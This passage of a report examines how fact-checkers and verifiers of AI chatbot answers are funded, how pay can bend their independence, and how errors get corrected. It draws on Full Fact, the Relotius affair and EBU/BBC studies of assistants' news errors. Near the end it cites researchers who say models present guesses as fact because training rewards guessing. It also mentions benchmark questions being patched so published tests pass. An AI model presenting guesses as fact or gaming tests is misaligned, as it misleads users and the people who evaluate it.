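Ryan's 2026 census for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, found that ten fact-checking projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The total fell from 464 to 441 over the year, and to 437 by June 2026. So about 7% of projects stopped in a very bad year, but there are still more than twice as many as at the end of 2016.

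### Closures, avoided topics and bent verdicts

A payer can harm a verifier by suddenly withdrawing funding, by steering it away from certain topics, or by getting it to change its verdicts. The evidence is strongest for sudden withdrawal of funding.

Logically Facts, an Irish organisation, closed in 2025 after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok. Full Fact survived a similar loss. In October 2025 it announced the end of its support from Google. The year before, Google had provided over £1 million, more than a third of the charity's income, directly or through funds that Google supports. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*, reports that the charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and is probably publishing fewer fact-checks. Full Fact (2025) thought that Google and other American technology companies felt a need to please the Trump administration.

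Not every closure had this cause. Ryan doesn't give a reason for each of the 30 or more, and 13 projects had ended in 2024, before Meta withdrew.

The evidence on avoided topics is mixed. Meta exempted politicians' claims from the programme, but partners could still check them on their own sites. FactCheckNI, a partner in Northern Ireland, says in *What is Facebook’s Third-Party Fact Checking Programme?* that it did so regularly. But Facebook then showed no label with the fact-check to users who had seen the claim. Full Fact's head of public affairs told Tobitt that the labels reach people who would never visit Full Fact's website.

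In the IFCN's survey, the share of organisations covering each topic fell. Climate science dropped from 75.2% to 55.5% and historical claims from 59.9% to 40.1%. Elections and political claims fell only from 95.6% to 87.6%, even though 2024 had been an exceptional year, with elections in 72 countries, according to Poynter (2025). The share of organisations that mainly check political content rose from 11% to 19%.

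Staff cuts fit the pattern better than fear of payers or politicians, since a smaller team may drop subjects that seem less urgent. Fear would probably have reduced coverage of political claims the most. But climate science is also politically sensitive, and the IFCN calls the reason for the decline unclear. The survey recorded only whether an organisation had covered a topic during the year, so it doesn't measure how many checks each one published.

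There is little evidence that fact-checkers changed verdicts to please Meta. Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018) denied the newspaper's claim that the company asked partners to prioritize debunking content about its advertisers. Even if true, the claim was about which statements the partners checked, not what they concluded. In the Starmer case, Facebook had the ratings removed, but Full Fact did not withdraw its article.

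Some organisations also criticise their payer in public, as the Oversight Board did. While Facebook was paying it, Full Fact (2020) complained that internet companies were not open about how they used AI to extend fact-checks to more posts. It also recommended that other companies copy Facebook's programme. That may have been sincere, but an organisation hoping for more contracts would recommend the same thing.

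Paid partners that criticize Meta publicly could still make small concessions to it in individual verdicts. A researcher could look for such concessions by comparing how paid partners and unpaid fact-checkers rated the same claims about Meta. None of the agreement studies described earlier separately analyzed claims in which a payer had an interest.

AI companies would have more at stake in the verdicts than Meta did. Meta paid for checks on what its users had posted, and usually had little reason to care whether a particular post was true. An AI company that paid for checks on its chatbot's answers would be paying someone to judge its own product. The lack of skewed verdicts in Meta's programme is therefore only weak evidence that verifiers paid by AI companies would be impartial.

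Even unspoken pressure could affect the results. In the earlier example of 100 claims with ten unsettled, a verifier that hopes to renew its contract could count the ten as true and report an error rate of 3%, while one that wants a striking headline could count them as false and report 13%. A reviewer might not be able to call any single verdict wrong. Verifiers can remove most of this freedom by publishing their rule for unsettled claims before they see the answers.

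### Pressure from courts, governments and employers

Fact-checkers also face threats from people who don't pay them. In the IFCN's survey, 20.4% of organisations had faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16.4% the year before. Three-quarters of them had budgets under $500,000, so even winning a case could ruin them. The IFCN runs a legal defence fund for this reason. A small organisation that published damaging results about an AI company's product might need similar help.

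Government authorities had pressured 29.2% of the organisations or interfered with their work. This question was new to the survey, so there is no trend yet. Harassment fell from 78% to 65%, but it can still end a project's work in a country. Ryan describes how Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after threats over her reporting on a 1982 airport bombing.

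Losing one funder can also push a fact-checker towards another that poses just as much of a conflict of interest. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center got most of its money from Meta. When that income shrank, its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, turned to government bodies and private companies. She says that the centre protects its editorial independence, and its work with the police on online scams went well. But the centre would find it harder to challenge a false statement by the police than one by a stranger on Facebook.

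Checkers employed by a publication are no safer. The *Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after nearly 20 years. Tegna, an American broadcasting group, ended its central fact-checking team in February 2025, and the conservative Daily Caller stopped updating its Check Your Fact site two months later. The Dispatch, another conservative publication, had promised to keep fact-checking without Meta's money, but it has updated its fact-check section only once since October 2025. Its editor says that some of its ordinary articles have included fact-checks and that he hopes to restart the section.

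### How far the IFCN's code protects independence

The IFCN's code requires signatories to disclose their funding, ownership, methods and corrections policy, and to document each fact-check so others can replicate it. An outside assessor and other fact-checkers review each signatory every year, according to an IFCN statement quoted by The Journal (2025), an Irish news site that took part in Meta's programme.

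Disclosing donations lets readers judge conflicts of interest for themselves. Full Fact publishes every donation above £25,000 with its purpose. Its list for 2025 shows about £407,000 from Meta and its British subsidiary, and about £360,000 from Google and a fund that carries Google's name, which together made up a quarter of its income. Readers can consider this when Full Fact writes about either company, but disclosure did not stop Google from ending its funding.

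The IFCN decides who meets its standards and also helps to fund many of the same organisations, sometimes with a platform's money. In 2025 Full Fact received £78,102 from the IFCN, and in earlier years it received IFCN grants backed by WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and by YouTube, which Google owns. More than half the organisations in the survey had IFCN support in 2025. These grants don't mean that the IFCN certifies anyone unfairly, but an assessor with no part in them would be more independent.

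Even when an outside assessment shows that an organisation follows its own rules, the payer may not respect the result. In the statement The Journal quotes, the IFCN said Meta had "consistently praised" the rigour of its standards, yet Zuckerberg dismissed the certified partners as biased. His charge is hard to settle, although in the count of PolitiFact's checks on Congress described earlier, Republicans were no more likely to be checked once other differences were accounted for.

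Replication gives the best protection against biased verdicts, because a critic can follow the same sources and show where the conclusion goes wrong. But it doesn't reveal which claims the fact-checker chose to ignore. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently tomorrow, so replicating a check of AI output requires the verifier to save the exact question, the full answer, the date, and the model's version and settings, along with the sources.

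### Who pays the people checking AI

AI companies rarely pay fact-checkers directly. In the IFCN's survey, four of 137 organisations (2.9%) had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% a year earlier. The figure understates the financial connection, since Google and Meta both build AI models and have long paid fact-checkers for other work.

Forum AI, the company behind NewsBench, depends much more on the AI industry. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reports that the company raised $3 million from investors, including the venture fund of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Its founders, Campbell Brown and Robbie Goldfarb, used to work at Meta. It charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and provides data that AI companies can use to train their models. It pays some of its experts, and others own shares in the company.

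In one post, Forum AI writes that it evaluates ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models, and that when it finds gaps, its experts "fill them with original content". In another, it says that it works with experts to create data on sensitive topics. HumanX's speaker biography, *Campbell Brown*, lists "AI labs, enterprises, and government contractors" among those Forum AI helps.

So Forum AI offers services to the kind of company it rates. None of these accounts identifies a client, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has ever paid it. In its launch post, Forum AI called NewsBench "an independent audit" without mentioning its investors or clients. NewsBench did not rate Perplexity or Meta, so it avoided the most direct conflicts, but Perplexity competes with all four developers that NewsBench rated.

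Forum AI's business could distort its results in either direction. A company that sells evaluations has a reason not to offend a large customer, but if it also sells the remedy, it has a reason to find many faults. Forum AI's headline was that 90% of answers about the midterm elections were materially flawed. Nothing shows that either motive affected the scores. Forum AI could resolve most of the doubt by publishing how much each company it rates has paid it, as Full Fact does with its donors.

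Full Fact's AI benchmark has a more independent source of money. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave £400,000 for the first year. But Full Fact's head of public affairs told Tobitt that he hopes Google will return as a funder, so Full Fact now publishes judgments on leading AI models while hoping for money from a company that makes one. Readers would want to know if talks with Google became serious.

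The broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study did not need an AI company's money, but they have a stake in the results. Chatbots use their journalism and compete with them for its audience, and poor results strengthen the broadcasters' call for more control over how chatbots use their work. The same was true of the earlier BBC round, in which 45 BBC journalists rated how assistants handled news questions and the BBC's own content, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*.

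The EBU's journalists rated the answers blind, so they could not favour one product over another, but they could still have been too strict with all four. They also have more at stake in sourcing than in accuracy. The BBC loses a visitor when an answer doesn't link to it, even if the answer is true, whereas a wrong date mainly hurts the reader. The finding that 20% of answers had significant inaccuracies is therefore less suspect than the finding that 31% had significant sourcing problems. The EBU could check whether its journalists were too strict by having people outside the news industry rate a random few hundred of the same answers.

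### Comparing ways to pay

A verifier's independence depends on who can cut off its money and who chose it in the first place.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | Who chooses the verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | The company, when the contract ends or sooner | The company | Forum AI's monthly fees |
| A pooled industry fund | Any member, unless contributions are binding | The fund's board | IFCN grants with platform backing come closest |
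| Grants | The foundation, usually after a year or a few years | The foundation | Full Fact's AI benchmark |
| Public money | A government or parliament | A public body | US foreign aid for journalism, until it ended |
| Subscriptions and donations | Individual supporters, a few at a time | Supporters, by deciding whom to pay | Full Fact's monthly donors |

Having the AI company pay the verifier is the simplest arrangement and the least independent. It suits private checks before a product's release, when the company wants to know about its own errors. If the results are for the public, the contract would have to meet at least four conditions: it runs for several years, lets the verifier choose the questions, lets the verifier publish everything, and sets a fee that does not depend on the results.

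Outside checks on AI companies' safety raise the same problem. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, proposed giving outside auditors access to confidential information so they could examine leading companies' safety and security practices. These audits would cover safety and internal controls, not whether a chatbot's answers are true.

Auditors of that kind need the company's cooperation to inspect confidential records. But anyone can ask a chatbot a question and check the answer, so people who verify outputs can turn down an AI company's money and still do most of their work. They would need the company's help to get records of what the chatbot had searched for and read.

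With a pooled fund, the industry still pays for verification, but no single company chooses the verifier. At the wages used earlier, having two people check a sample of about 2,900 claims would cost $27,000. Monthly samples from five chatbots would cost about $1.6 million a year, before editors and software. Each company's share would be $324,000, which is less than Meta paid Full Fact in 2025. If the companies paid three years in advance, none of them could punish a bad result by leaving. They could still appoint a friendly board, so most of its members would need to come from outside the industry.

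Grants became fact-checkers' largest source of income in 2025. Foundations seldom care which chatbot scores best, but their priorities can change. The grant for Full Fact's benchmark covers only one year, and a verifier that tracks error rates over time needs funding for longer.

Public money can last longer, but the claims being checked may be about the politicians who control it. It can also disappear quickly, as it did when the closure of the US Agency for International Development cut funding for journalists in many countries, including at another organisation that Baatar runs in Mongolia. A government that funds checks on chatbots might also object if a check showed that a chatbot had correctly contradicted a minister.

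Individual supporters are the least likely to leave all at once. More than 2,000 people give to Full Fact every month. Individual donations and the tax relief on them provided £426,692 in 2025, or 14% of its income. Selling subscriptions is harder, because 96.4% of the organisations in the IFCN's survey put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall. Chatbots may make it harder still. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told its 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Businesses choosing a reliable chatbot might pay for detailed results, and they would want accurate ones. But the public would not benefit if only those businesses could read the results.

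Having several payers helps with all of these problems, provided they don't all leave for the same reason. If each payer has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, a verifier that gets 60% of its income from one payer has a 10% chance of losing that income. If five payers each provide 20% and decide independently, at least three would have to withdraw to cause the same loss, which has a probability of under 1%. In 2025, however, Meta ended its American programme, Google stopped funding Full Fact, TikTok's share of fact-checkers' income halved, and American foreign aid for journalism collapsed. If one political change can drive away all five payers, the chance of a 60% loss rises back towards 10%. A verifier that already depends on technology companies would gain more protection from a foundation and a few thousand small donors than from another technology company.

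## Getting errors corrected

An error stays in a text until someone with the authority to change it does so. At a magazine, the checker brings each unresolved point to a closing meeting with the writer and editor shortly before the article goes to press. The checker presents the evidence and suggests new wording, the writer may object, and the editor decides.

Checkers can come under pressure to accept less than a correction. One of *Der Spiegel*'s checkers told the commission on Claas Relotius that, shortly before printing, editors quite often wanted facts bent until a text was "just about no longer wrong". According to *Der Spiegel*, they wanted to save a thesis that somebody had already presented at an editorial conference.

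Public fact-checkers can only publish their verdict or, where a platform such as Facebook allows it, have the claim labeled. Third parties who check chatbots can usually only publish their verdict, because an answer in a private conversation leaves no public post to label.

### How rarely newspapers corrected themselves

Newspapers controlled their own text but corrected few of the errors in it. In 2007 Scott Maier, the journalism professor who surveyed newspapers' sources, presented a study of 3,600 stories from ten American dailies. Sources found factual errors in 1,220 of them. Slate reports that the papers corrected 23 of those stories, just under 2%, and that no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

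Most people who noticed an error never told the newspaper. Only 130 sources in the study said they had asked for a correction. In Maier's earlier survey of one newspaper, the *News & Observer*, 262 sources found mistakes but only 1% contacted the paper about them, according to WNYC. Some didn't know whom to speak to.

Asking seldom helped either. The 130 requests led to four corrections. Some of the requests were probably mistaken. In the San Jose study, reporters accepted 46% of alleged factual errors. If only that share of the requests were justified, the papers still corrected just one in 15 of the real errors that sources reported to them. Yet most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error, as Maier (2009) points out in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting*. That year the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman discovered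 a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them from 2004.

A publication that prints many corrections is not necessarily less accurate than one that prints few. The *New York Times* went from about one correction a day in 1982 to nine a day in 2004, and a Slate writer attributed the increase mainly to the paper's having begun to invite complaints by email and a free phone line. But Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) describes research in which corrections left people better informed and less trusting of the news outlet. An AI company that published its corrections could expect the same reaction, which gives it a reason to fix errors quietly.

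### The warning that *Der Spiegel* ignored

The reader who found the errors in Relotius's story about the First World War shell edited specialist magazines. On 11 November 2015 he sent the chief editors' office a calm, detailed email. The secretaries forwarded it the same day to the editor-in-chief and the head of Relotius's section. The editor-in-chief later recalled asking the section head to answer it, but had not checked that he did. The section head could not remember the email, and the IT department found no trace of it in his account. Neither man asked the fact-checkers to look at the story again. The reader said he never received an acknowledgement, and Relotius kept inventing stories for three more years.

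Other warnings failed for different reasons. In April 2017 a resident of Fergus Falls, a Minnesota town that Relotius had written about, tweeted at the magazine that his article was fiction, but nobody at the magazine noticed. In July 2018 a reader sent Relotius an annotated copy of his story about the death penalty, saying she suspected he had made it up. He replied the next day, so graciously that she dropped the idea. In 2014, by contrast, the Swiss magazine *NZZ Folio* printed a correction and stopped working with him after a reader noticed inconsistencies in his piece about a Finnish hair salon.

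Juan Moreno's warning in November 2018 reached the right people, but they were slow to act on it. Two weeks after his first call, the magazine printed a cover story on the climate that included passages by Relotius set in Kiribati, where he had never been.

The commission recommended that section heads or fact-checkers, never the author, look into reported errors. It also wanted the magazine to answer every letter and print corrections regularly. Until then, some staff had thought the print edition shouldn't mention its errors at all.

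Fehrle, who sat on the commission, reports in *The shock* that the magazine adopted stricter rules for research and documentation and set up an ombuds office, where the head of the legal department, a fact-checker and a senior news editor follow up complaints. The editors had promised an independent office, but all three work for the company. People who want to remain anonymous can write to an outside lawyer instead.

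SPIEGEL-Gruppe's complaints procedure, the *Verfahrensordnung Hinweisgebersystem*, sets a deadline of seven days for acknowledging a complaint and three months for a substantive response. These deadlines cover only non-editorial complaints, such as those about suppliers. The procedure sets no deadline for answering a reader who suspects that a story is invented.

### Why a chatbot is harder to correct

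When a magazine corrects an article on its website, every later reader sees the corrected text. A chatbot generates a new answer each time, so it can repeat an error in different wording. In late May 2025, after Leo XIV had succeeded Pope Francis, three assistants told broadcasters that Francis was still pope. ChatGPT described him as the first Jesuit in the post. Copilot named him as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April. Gemini suggested looking for more about him on the website of the Dutch broadcaster NOS. A filter written to catch one of these answers could easily have missed the other two.

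Correcting the pope's name would also have left similar errors in place. The EBU reports that ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office, and that Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. All these answers give old information as current.

People harmed by an AI's error may never learn of it. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan. The police had actually started the new investigation while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's journalist called the error "materially unfair" to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint. The police could have seen a broadcaster's mistake and complained, but they can't see what ChatGPT tells its users.

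AI companies have one advantage over newspapers. A single change to a model or its search system can improve millions of answers, including answers to questions no verifier has asked. To make such a change, a company has to find what causes the errors. OpenAI researchers quoted by the EBU argue that models present guesses as fact partly because training and testing reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. If they are right, removing individual false statements will do little to fix this.

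Sometimes the verifier should also write to the sources that published the error. For example, other chatbots may repeat the misquotation of Justin Trudeau until the news outlets that published it correct their articles.

### What to send the company

A company can act on an error only if its engineers can reproduce it and see what kind of fault it is. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. A report on that answer could look like this:

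| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "What does NATO do?", with the exact request to use CBC's reporting |
| Conditions | Date, time, country and language; free version of Copilot; model not shown |
| Answer | The full text with its links, saved as it appeared |
| Evidence | NATO's membership list, which shows that Sweden joined in 2024 as the 32nd member |
| Smallest correction | Change 30 to 32, and say that Sweden has joined |
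| Category | Out-of-date information, from an out-of-date source |
| Frequency | How many of ten new conversations produce the same error |

The categories come from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC published with their study. It says that a good answer is accurate, gives the necessary context, separates opinion from fact, and is clear about its sources. It then lists 38 ways answers fail, in seven groups, with a definition and examples from the study for each.

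Such fine distinctions are useful because similar errors can need different fixes. The CBC article that Copilot cited was correct when it appeared in 2023, so Copilot needed to give more weight to dates. Perplexity told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, although he spent four of them as prime minister. LRT thought Perplexity had misread a source which said he had *ruled* for 25 years. A newer source would not have prevented that mistake. The categories overlap, however, so two verifiers may classify the same error differently. They need a common rule before they compare totals.

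The company should have a chance to reply before the verifier publishes. The reply may show that the verifier's evidence is out of date or that the verifier was too strict, since experts often disagree about whether a claim is false. The verifier must see the reply in time to answer it. Relotius gave his editors a written defence on 20 November 2018, but they didn't show it to Moreno until 10 December, so for three weeks nobody challenged the new forgeries it contained. The verifier should keep the final say over the verdict and publish the company's objections beside it.

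*Der Spiegel*'s deadlines for non-editorial complaints would suit most reports. An AI company would acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what it has changed within three months. Three months is too long for a wrong polling date or a dangerous dose, and a verifier who finds one should publish at once. The verifier also needs to know whom to contact. The American Press Institute advises newsrooms to put one person in charge of corrections and to decide in advance who handles requests, so that they don't pile up. AI companies could do the same and publish the contact details.

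Verifiers can keep a public log of each error report, the reply and the result of the retest, so the record doesn't depend on a company that would prefer to fix errors quietly. News organisations have a particular interest in such a log. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### Retesting with new questions

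Repeating only the questions a chatbot got wrong is a poor test of whether the company has fixed anything, because chatbots' answers vary. Full Fact called its first benchmark report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions wrongly on any given day. If it gets 30 wrong on Sunday and the verifier repeats only those on Monday, it will get about nine wrong, and it will look as if the company has fixed 70% of the errors. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the false improvement is usually smaller, but repeating all 100 questions avoids it.

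Even the full set is unreliable once the company has seen it. Engineers could write a special rule for each of the 30 failures. The chatbot would then score perfectly on the published questions and still get 30% of new ones wrong. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a chatbot that searches the web may find the verifier's report, which could include the questions with the correct answers.

The retest therefore needs new questions of the same kind. The verifier can write all the questions at the start, use a random half for the first test and save the other half for the retest, since the company can see any question its chatbot receives. With about 120 questions in each half, the verifier would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 15%.

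Retesting for out-of-date answers needs a different method, because a question about a recent change gets easier as the change gets older. A newer model may know that Sweden is in NATO and still miss last month's change of government. The verifier should therefore write the second set of questions just before the retest, about changes as recent as those in the first set were at the first test.

### Whether outside findings lead to change

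The BBC tested the same four assistants twice, the second time as part of the EBU study.

| Significant issues in the BBC's tests | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |

The overall fall of 14 points has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The six-point fall in inaccuracy is within its margin of about seven points, so it could be due to chance.

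The BBC's criticism may have contributed to the improvement, but the comparison can't show that it did. The companies were updating their products anyway. Gemini's rate of significant inaccuracies fell the most, from 46% to 25%, but by the second round it was running on 2.5 Flash, which Google had released only that spring. ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o in both rounds, did not become more accurate, and neither did Perplexity. The questions and some definitions also changed between rounds, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which probably made the second results look worse.

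In the BBC's results, the number of answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 in the first round, mostly Gemini's, to one in the second, which looks like a response to the BBC. But across all the broadcasters in the second round, Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. Google may have fixed the problem only where the BBC had complained about it, or Gemini may have worked better with the BBC's site than with most others.

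A verifier could measure its influence by reporting a random half of the fault categories it finds and withholding the rest until after the retest. If the reported faults became rarer and the others did not, the reports would be the likely cause. The verifier would have to leave dangerous errors out of the experiment and report them immediately.

The clearest documented responses by AI companies are narrow. Bing, for example, removed its AI summaries for the questions it had failed in the NPR test that Huo describes. That spared users those false answers, but it doesn't show that Bing had become better at recognising propaganda.

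In 2025 the EBU called on AI companies to publish their error rates regularly, by language and country, and to enter a formal dialogue with news organisations to agree standards for accuracy. Advanced Television reports that the EBU was still calling for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news in July 2026, at a side event of a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva.
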